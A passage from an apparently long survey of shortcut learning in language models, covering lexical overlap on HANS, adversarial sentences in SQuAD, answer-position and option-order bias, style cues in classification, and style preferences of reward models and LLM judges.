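| GPT-4, plain | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
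| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 94.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 61.3 | 96.0 / 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, plain | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, plain | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, demonstrations | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 / 69.7 | 69.6 / 44.7 | 72.0 / 25.3 |

With a plain prompt, Llama 2 70B made many errors on both kinds of item. With three demonstrations, its results almost exactly matched the pattern of a model that follows the rules, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs barely changed (57.7% to 57.8%). That accuracy is too high for a model that answers "entailment" to everything. ChatGLM3-6B, a smaller open model, scored 100% on entailed and 0% on non-entailed items for all three rules when it had demonstrations, but only 35.6% on MultiNLI, so it may have been answering "entailment"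 regardless of the input.

GPT-4 did very well on lexical overlap items but missed more than a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence items. Step-by-step reasoning improved its accuracy on constituent items but lowered it on subsequence items. Gemini-Pro's written reasoning on one subsequence item shows how this can happen. It called the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" "syntactically identical" to the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers".

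Some of these sentences are hard for people too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin. GPT-4's errors on subsequence items may therefore come partly from misparsing difficult grammar.

Yuan and colleagues also asked models whether two texts meant the same thing. They tested them on ordinary pairs of questions from Quora and on PAWS, a dataset of pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning because of word order. GPT-4's score fell from 73.7% on the Quora pairs to 64.2% on PAWS, and Gemini-Pro's fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. The models called pairs duplicates more often on PAWS, as they would if they relied on shared words. But the two datasets differ in other ways, so word overlap may not explain the whole drop.

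### Whether unfamiliar grammar explains the failures

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that HANS changes more than the link between overlap and label. Two items with complete overlap but different labels must differ in some other feature, such as a passive verb or the word "probably". A model may fail because it has not learned how that feature affects entailment. Many of the constructions in HANS's non-entailed items are rare in MultiNLI.

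To check this, they took models fine-tuned on MultiNLI and compared their accuracy on HANS with their accuracy on MultiNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS: entailed | HANS: non-entailed | High-overlap MultiNLI: entailed | High-overlap MultiNLI: non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

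RoBERTa-large scored 44 points lower on non-entailed items than on entailed ones in HANS, but only 3.5 points lower in MultiNLI. The model therefore appears to rely on word overlap much more in HANS than in MultiNLI, so a low HANS score overstates how often this shortcut would cause errors on ordinary text.

But the MultiNLI items may be too easy. A hypothesis with 80% overlap can still contain a new "not", so a model can answer "contradiction" by using the negation shortcut. Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain why BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, since "The lawyer saw the doctor" is a very simple sentence. The objection is strongest for items with unusual constructions and for RoBERTa-large. It is weaker for BERT, which showed a 14-point gap even on MultiNLI's own sentences.

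### Overlap in models from 2024 to 2026

Newer models do better on HANS, but the published results are mostly overall scores. Min and colleagues report 82% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three open models with and without three MultiNLI demonstrations.

| Model | MultiNLI, no demonstrations | HANS, no demonstrations | HANS, demonstrations |
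|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 65.5 | 69.9 |

Guessing scores 50% on HANS and 33% on MultiNLI, so the raw scores understate how much worse the models do on HANS. Demonstrations from MultiNLI helped all three models, though they didn't help Llama 2 70B in the earlier test. Qwen's 76% could come from equal accuracy on both kinds of item, or from perfect accuracy on entailed items and near-chance accuracy on the rest. No one seems to have published separate scores for the two kinds for models from 2025 or 2026.

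An experiment with GPT-4o shows why the split still matters. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "no" more often on both datasets, which happened to help on HANS.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (2025). They gave it 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, chosen so that each label was correct for a third of them. It answered "entailment" for 43.1% of the pairs and "neutral" for only 21.4%. On a similar set with less than 20% overlap, it answered "entailment" for 31.6% and "neutral" for 37.2%. The model still favoured entailment when overlap was high, though far less than BERT did on HANS. High-overlap pairs also tend to be similar in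 meaning, which could account for some of the difference between the two sets.

Sun and colleagues also wrote items that combine high overlap with four other cues for entailment, including a short hypothesis and a man in a typically male occupation. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, scored 61.1%. Extended reasoning raised their scores by only one to two points. These scores are poor evidence about overlap because every neutral item also tests whether the model assumes a person's gender. The premise describes someone with a name such as Alex without giving a gender, the hypothesis calls the person "he", and the correct answer is "neutral" because Alex might be a woman. On items with only the occupation cue, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" to just 6.3%, so assumptions about gender could explain most of its errors on the combined items.

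Another check is to shuffle the words of each sentence, which leaves lexical overlap unchanged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this with four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. The models kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI and at most 27% on any part of ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. A model that relied only on shared words would have lost no accuracy, so these models also use word order. The remaining above-chance accuracy could come from overlap, from words such as "not", or from meaning that a reader could still piece together.

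### Finding the sentence that resembles the question

In extractive question answering, the corresponding shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take an answer of the right kind from it. This often works because a sentence that answers a question usually repeats some of its words.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for reliance on shared words with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the added sentence might be "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

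A program made these sentences. It changed names, numbers and some other words in the question, chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. For each question, Jia and Liang used the approved sentence that made the model's answer worst.

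The average F1 score of sixteen models from 2016 and 2017 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Choosing the worst sentence accounts for part of the drop, but the average was still only about 47 when one approved sentence was picked at random. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 in this easier version.

Among questions that four of the models had answered correctly before, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

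Two further results suggest that the models relied on shared words. First, the added sentence misled the models more often on long questions than on short ones. Changing one word of a long question leaves many others for the added sentence to share. Second, Jia and Liang replaced the added sentence with ten words of gibberish, chosen by searching for the combination that lowered performance most. The four models' average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7 when the search could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only common English words.

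Retraining gave one of the models, BiDAF, only narrow protection. Training on paragraphs with added sentences raised its F1 on the original test from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen in training. No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026.

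## Where the answer stands: position in question answering

When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with a misleading last sentence, the model apparently learned to ignore last sentences, which is a position shortcut. Ko, Lee and colleagues studied such shortcuts directly in *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) by training models on passages where the sentence containing the answer was always in the same position.

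### Training on answers from one sentence

SQuAD's training set has 87,599 questions, and about a third of them (28,263) have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko and colleagues trained BiDAF, BERT and XLNet on only those questions. They kept the passages whole, so the input still included the later sentences, but the answer was never in them. Because a smaller training set lowers scores by itself, they also trained each model on a random sample of the same number of questions.

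The table shows F1 on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. The last two columns break down the scores of the models trained on first-sentence answers.

| Model | Trained on all questions | Trained on random sample | Trained on first-sentence answers | Of these: answer in first sentence | Of these: answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
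| BiDAF | 76.5 | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 88.6 | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

The smaller training set lowered BERT's score by less than 4 points, and the skew in answer positions lowered it by another 48. BERT could still find an answer in the first sentence, but it found few elsewhere.

When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each training passage but kept the same questions and answers, BERT's F1 rose to 81.9, so the questions themselves had not caused the low score. Training on only the first sentence of each passage worked nearly as well (81.2), probably because the model never saw later sentences that it could learn to rule out.

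The effect was weaker for later sentences. BERT scored 43.1 after training only on second-sentence answers, 52.9 for the third sentence and 58.0 for the fourth, even though these training sets were smaller. Ko and colleagues point out that sentence boundaries vary more between passages further into the text, which makes position a less exact cue. They also found that training only on first-sentence answers lowered BERT's F1 from 69.9 to 28.0 on NewsQA, which uses news articles, and from 78.8 to 56.8 on Natural Questions, which uses Google searches. The higher scores came from the full training sets, so having less data may explain some of these drops.

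A milder skew toward the first sentence did no visible harm. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where the first sentence contained far more answers than any other, scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making position a perfect cue in training, but it doesn't establish that ordinary SQuAD models relied on position.

### Why predicting start and end points makes the rule easy to learn

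These models select an answer from the passage instead of writing one. They give each word one score for being the answer's first word and another for being its last. Training raises the scores of the correct start and end points relative to all the others.

BERT's input also includes the position of each word. If every answer in the training data lies in the first sentence, the model can reduce its error on every training example by giving low scores to all later positions, whatever the question is. It then has to understand the question only well enough to choose among the words of the first sentence.

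XLNet uses the distances between words instead of absolute position numbers. It lost somewhat less than BERT but still lost 43 points compared with the random sample, so a model can learn the rule without absolute position numbers. Ko and colleagues expected models that generate their answers as text to lose less, but left that test for later work.

Their most effective remedy was to supply the position rule from outside during training. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to position i, bᵢ a measure of how often answers occur there in the training data, and g a weight. Training then scores the combined prediction

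p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g × log bᵢ).

During training, the added term already favors the first sentence, so the model gains little by learning to favor it too. At test time, the model uses only pᵢ.

With g fixed at 1, BERT's F1 rose only to 42.2. It reached 81.6 when the model learned a value of g for each example, with an average g of 7.4. This is probably because Ko and colleagues set log bᵢ to 1 in the first sentence, where every answer was, and 0 elsewhere. The added term therefore favors the first sentence by a factor of only about 2.7 when g is 1, compared with more than 1,600 when g is 7.4.

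### Three meanings of "position bias"

Researchers use "position bias" to mean three things: a learned rule about where answers appear, a consistent preference for some option letters or slots, and weaker use of some parts of a long input.

A model fine-tuned on examples with the answer in the first sentence may reply "1889", the year construction began, because that date is in the first sentence. A model biased toward option A may choose whichever year is listed there, even without demonstrations in the prompt. A model given twenty documents may miss the opening date if it is in the tenth, although it would have found the date in the first.

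Only the fine-tuned model learned its error from task data. If its training passages had been shuffled, it would probably have answered 1894. The model that tends to choose option A had no examples of the task to learn this from. The model that misses the tenth document is not linking a position to a particular answer, since the document's position does not determine which wrong answer it gives.

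Song and colleagues class a preference for certain option slots as instinctive. They reserve "position" for an acquired shortcut, in which a model relies on where a particular piece of text appears in the demonstrations. But they also use "position" for a model's tendency to neglect the middle of long inputs, which can occur without any demonstrations.

### Moving the correct option

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on option order in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and moved every correct answer to the same letter. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four of their models with no demonstrations in the prompt.

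| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5-Turbo with the options in their original order, but 3 points above it when the correct answer was always A. The preferred letter differed between models, and even between sizes of Llama trained on the same data, which suggests that models do not simply copy the letter frequencies in their training data.

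Since option A normally comes first, a preference for it could be for the letter or for the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured the preference as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so its preference was mostly for letters. However, Llama 30B still had a pronounced preference without letters, and Llama 2 70B's preference grew slightly on MMLU. For these open models, removing the letters also changed the scoring method, which then used the probability of each option's text.

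Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger effects. On one set of logic puzzles, the gap between the best and worst orders was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. But they chose the best and worst orders using the correct answers, so a model that guessed at random would also show a large gap without preferring any position.

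Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often a model's answers change from which letters the changed answers favor. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so each option appears once at each letter. If the model always chooses the same option, that question adds one answer to every letter. Only questions on which the choice changes can make the totals uneven, and so

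overall unevenness = flip rate × skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the choice changes. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of answers on all questions. Skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only on questions where the choice changes.

For example, suppose two models both answer A 40% of the time and each of the other letters 20% of the time. One might change its choice on 20% of questions and always answer A on those. The other might change its choice on 40% of questions and answer A on 62.5% of those. Both have an unevenness of 0.087, but the second model is unstable on twice as many questions.

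Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Models changed their choices mostly on questions where they gave their top two options similar probabilities. Position therefore seems to matter most when a model is unsure, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had conjectured.

### Option order and long inputs in current models

Newer models are usually, but not always, less sensitive to option order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving all correct MMLU answers to one letter. The table shows the accuracy gap in points between the best and worst letters, with the models' extended reasoning modes off. In the 2023 test, the gap was 27 points for Llama 30B and 13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

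| Model | Plain prompt | Five demonstrations | Step-by-step reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model is clearly the least robust, but size makes little consistent difference among the others, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Averaged over the four prompts, for example, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning helped more consistently, and position barely affected two DeepSeek models with their reasoning modes on.

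Testing only in English can miss problems in other languages. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic.

Demonstrations raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points. The model may have learned a preference from the demonstrations if some letters were correct more often in them, but Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts. They first suggest that an uneven spread of letters may add to the bias, and later that enforcing an even spread may make it worse.

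*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. But total accuracy is a weak test of position preference, because a model that favors A can gain on questions where shuffling moves the correct answer to A and lose on questions where it moves the correct answer away from A. The share of answers that changed is more informative, and it was between 0.5% and 6.2% for the leading models tested and between 25% and 30% for small ones.

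Strong models can still favor an answer for its position when no answer is clearly correct. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models policy choices with the options in random order. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. On another two-option set, all three chose each position about equally often, so the preference depends on the questions as well as the model.

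Li and colleagues tested long inputs by giving models 20 documents and placing the one that contained the answer at five different positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 points across positions for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier work had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 when the relevant document was in the middle. Most models in Li and colleagues' study still did best with the document at the start or end, but with 500 questions per language, a gap of 2 points could be chance. The other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the relevant one than documents on the same subject as the question would be.

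### Training with most answers at option C

A model can also learn to prefer an option letter as a shortcut if that letter is correct more often than the others in the task's training data. Data written by language models may be skewed in this way. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions seldom put the correct answer at D. Llama models favored A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favor B.

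Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested a much stronger skew in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025). They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MMLU questions with about 75% of the correct answers at C, then tested it on questions with correct answers spread evenly over the letters. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. An even spread of errors would give 25%.

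Accuracy on the balanced test set fell only slightly. A model that always answered C would have scored 25%, so this model must still have used the questions' content. It may have chosen C mainly when it was unsure, which would fit the results on option order. Because C was always the third option, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the model learned to favor the letter or the position.

COCONUT is a training method that replaces written reasoning steps with internal vectors that the model feeds back into itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that it encourages shortcuts. But their MMLU test did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, which might have produced the same preference for option C.

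Shuffling the options in the training data removes this cue. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a warning from one training program's documentation that options stay in their listed order by default, "so the model can learn a position prior". Shuffling does not remove cues in the options' wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from legal questions and placed the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. Average scores stayed within about 2 points of those in the original order, so slot preference did not explain how the models found correct answers.

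### Padding a sentence

In their 2024 position test, Yuan and colleagues padded the sentences of NLI items with clauses such as "and red is red". With a plain prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 67.4% and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 56.2%, while Llama 2 13B's rose slightly, from 54.3% to 55.4%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell by about 6 points.

Yuan and colleagues also compared padding at the start and end of the premise and of the hypothesis. Seven of the eight models did worst with padding at the start of a sentence, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely more on how sentences begin. The exception, GPT-4, scored 71.2% with padding at the end of the hypothesis and between 76% and 80% with padding elsewhere.

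These results do not show that the models learned a position rule. Yuan and colleagues spread the padding evenly over the three labels, so its position could not predict the answer, and the plain prompt contained no demonstrations from which the models could learn such a rule. The padding may have distracted the models, as their written reasoning sometimes suggested.

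## How a text is written: reviews rewritten in another style

Style shortcuts are harder to test than shortcuts based on single words or positions. An experimenter can insert a word or repeat a clause without changing the rest of the text, but changing the style means rewriting every sentence, which may also change the meaning.

Style can easily become linked to a label in real data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and rate harshly, while other drinkers write casually and rate generously. A model trained on these reviews may predict a low rating for a favourable review because it is written formally. Zhou and colleagues knew of no classification dataset that varied style on purpose, so they made one.

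### Pairing a style with a rating

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rewrote reviews from Yelp and short texts from Go Emotions. For the register test, it rewrote each text either formally, with complex sentences and professional language, or casually, with short sentences and everyday words. For the author test, it imitated either William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway. In the Hemingway style, one complaint about a beer began "The mouthfeel? A damn mess."

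Formal English went with high ratings and casual English with low ones, and the anti-shortcut test set reversed this pairing, following the same scheme as the "honestly" experiment. In the emotion data at full strength, none of the neutral texts were formal, compared with a third of the amusement texts, two thirds of the joy texts and all of the excitement texts. In the author test, Shakespeare's style replaced formal English and Hemingway's replaced casual English.

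The table gives macro F1 on the ordinary test set and then on the anti-shortcut set, after fine-tuning with the cue at full strength.

| Model | Yelp, register | Yelp, author | Emotions, register | Emotions, author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .612 → .397 | .605 → .271 | .805 → .313 | .642 → .192 |
| Llama 2 7B | .648 → .618 | .626 → .572 | .707 → .348 | .573 → .259 |
| Llama 2 13B | .517 → .417 | .556 → .422 | .754 → .398 | .496 → .157 |
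| Llama 3 8B | .646 → .395 | .515 → .432 | .735 → .421 | .569 → .202 |

On the emotion data, every model lost between .31 and .49. For the three Llama models, style caused a larger loss than the word "honestly" in five of six comparisons, and the two losses were almost equal in the sixth. On Yelp, style caused the larger loss in only two of six. Models may have relied on style more in the emotion data because the texts are short and the training set had only 1,619 of them, leaving less content to learn from.

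Llama 3's drop of .25 on Yelp with register is probably larger than the real effect, because its accuracy fell only from 69.5% to 61.0%. The two measures should be close on a test set with equal numbers of each rating.

Style cues also hurt A2R (2021), a training method that had worked well against another cue. A2R selects the sentences that seem to justify a label and classifies the text from those alone. Its macro F1 on Yelp hardly changed (.505 to .501) when the cue was a country or city in an added opening sentence. It fell from .511 to .191 when the cue was register and from .489 to .127 when the cue was author style, both larger drops than BERT's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that A2R can identify and leave out a single irrelevant sentence. It presumably cannot leave out style, because style is present in every sentence.

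### Whether the rewriting changed the labels

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the true rating of some middling reviews, though they doubt that it turned positive reviews into negative ones. Their prompts for formal and casual English included an instruction to keep the original meaning, but their prompts for the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway did not. They checked a sample by hand and had GPT-4 score how well the rewritten texts preserved the attitude of the originals. The average scores ranged from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5, where 4 means "75% similar".

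Rewriting seems more likely to make the emotion labels wrong than the ratings. In the anti-shortcut set, all the excited texts are in Hemingway's terse style and all the neutral ones are in Shakespeare's. A neutral remark may no longer be neutral once it is full of Shakespearean exclamations, and a reader might then agree with a model answer that was marked wrong.

But changed labels cannot explain most of the drop. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the strength of the cue in training from 1 to 0.6, BERT's accuracy on the reversed register test for emotions rose from 30.2% to 70.0%. The test reversed the styles at full strength both times, so the improvement must have come from the change in training.

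They also tested the Llama models on the original texts. After training with author style as the cue, Llama 3 classified 84.0% of the original emotion texts correctly, 74.8% of the rewritten texts with the usual pairing of style and emotion, and 17.6% with the pairing reversed. The model could therefore recognise the emotions, and it had seen both styles in training, so the fall from 74.8% to 17.6% suggests that it had learned to predict emotion from style. The smaller drop from 84.0% to 74.8% suggests that the rewriting itself also lowered accuracy.

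### Premises in biblical English

The biblical-English test by Yuan and colleagues also changed the style of texts, but did not pair the style with any particular label. A program called STRAP rewrote the premises, while the hypotheses stayed in modern English. One premise contains the words "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here".

With a plain prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.0% and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 62.5%, while Llama 2 13B's barely changed (54.3% to 53.8%). Neither demonstrations nor step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 much. It scored between 69% and 72% on the rewritten pairs with all four kinds of prompt. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell more with step-by-step reasoning (79.0% to 51.7%) than without it (74.5% to 64.0%).

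As with the padded sentences, these drops are not evidence of a shortcut, because neither the test items nor the demonstrations linked biblical English to a label. The models may have had trouble with the unfamiliar English, or the rewriting may have made some labels incorrect. Yuan and colleagues do not report checking whether the labels still held.

Song and colleagues list both kinds of result under text style, which they class as an acquired shortcut, but only Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model had linked a style to a label. No one seems to have published a repeat of either test on models from 2025 or 2026.

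### Length, lists and confidence in models that grade answers

Recent work on style cues mostly concerns models that grade other models' answers. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train chatbots. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. If these models favor a style, chatbots can learn to write in it and can rank higher for using it.

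Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better, so any style that is more common among the preferred answers can become a cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of such pairs. When only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time.

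In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Skywork. They tested it on RM-Bench, which works like an anti-shortcut test set. Each item has a better and a worse answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The model chose the better answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the worse answer was more elaborate, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

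Wang and colleagues then retrained the model on the same pairs but changed how much each pair counted. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer had the style the model preferred, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer had it. At least part of this preference must therefore have come from the training data. But the short answers also contain less detail, so RM-Bench does not fully separate style from completeness.

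To hold content fixed more strictly, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that traces of machine rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions for each feature and tested four reward models and three LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

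The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The preference for longer versions may partly reflect their added content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the longer answer adds a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired Markdown-formatted text with the same content in plain prose. Five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 compared 50 such pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. The share of verdicts for Markdown exceeded the share for prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the gap to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

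Confident tone is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can add a hedge without changing the answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on questions from four benchmarks. Hedging the correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

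Newer reward models do not always favour longer answers. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to an average of 477. An older reward model chose the correct solution over a wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long, sometimes preferring a shorter wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected it.

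In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model paraphrased all the answers in a benchmark, changing their vocabulary and sentence structure, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most about 2 percentage points. The models' choices on this benchmark therefore seem to have depended little on differences in phrasing between the good and bad answers. This does not conflict with the RM-Bench results, because the test did not deliberately give the worse answers a more attractive style.

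### When style is a fair part of the judgement

Whether style is a fair cue depends on what the grader has to judge. Headings and lists are irrelevant when the task is to pick the correct solution, but they may matter when the task is to pick the answer a person would find more useful, because formatting can make an answer easier to follow.

The judges' preference for Markdown varied by subject in a way that partly fits this. The table shows Soumik's results as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. A value of 1 means the judge always chose Markdown, and a negative value means it chose prose more often.

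| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

All four judges favored Markdown least in creative writing, where headings and lists are seldom useful. Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

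Another check is to compare the models' preferences with people's. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, against 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other judges. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the 57% is a rough estimate. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements for each of 100 pairs. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. When the researchers trained the reward models to disfavor lists, their choices differed from the human majority's on 17.3% of the pairs, up from 12.6%. By this measure, much of the preference for lists was justified, and removing it made the models worse.

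Longer answers are often better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, the longer of two answers was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of the human comparisons. A grader that always chose the longer answer would get nearly all of these right, so the comparisons cannot show whether a grader is judging quality or length.

Soumik used padded and shortened answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. For the padded set, a model expanded answers without adding new facts. For the shortened set, a program cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time, which is reasonable because the shortened answers were missing content. On the padded set, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 40 and 44 percentage points,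 while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. However, 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals, so the longer version was not always the padded one.

Fein and colleagues set a narrower standard for length. A grader may take length into account, as long as extra words do not make it choose a wrong answer over a correct one. By this standard, penalising length can be as much a fault as rewarding it.

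Confidence is fair evidence that an answer is correct only if confident answers are correct more often. Fein and colleagues argue that a good grader should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The reward models instead ranked the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one.

Human preferences are a poor check here, because people may also be swayed by tone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and language models tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models, and the study suggests that the models' confident, emphatic style may have helped them persuade. A grader could therefore match human preferences closely and still reward wrong answers for sounding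 confident.

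## What a text is about: food, place names and beer aroma

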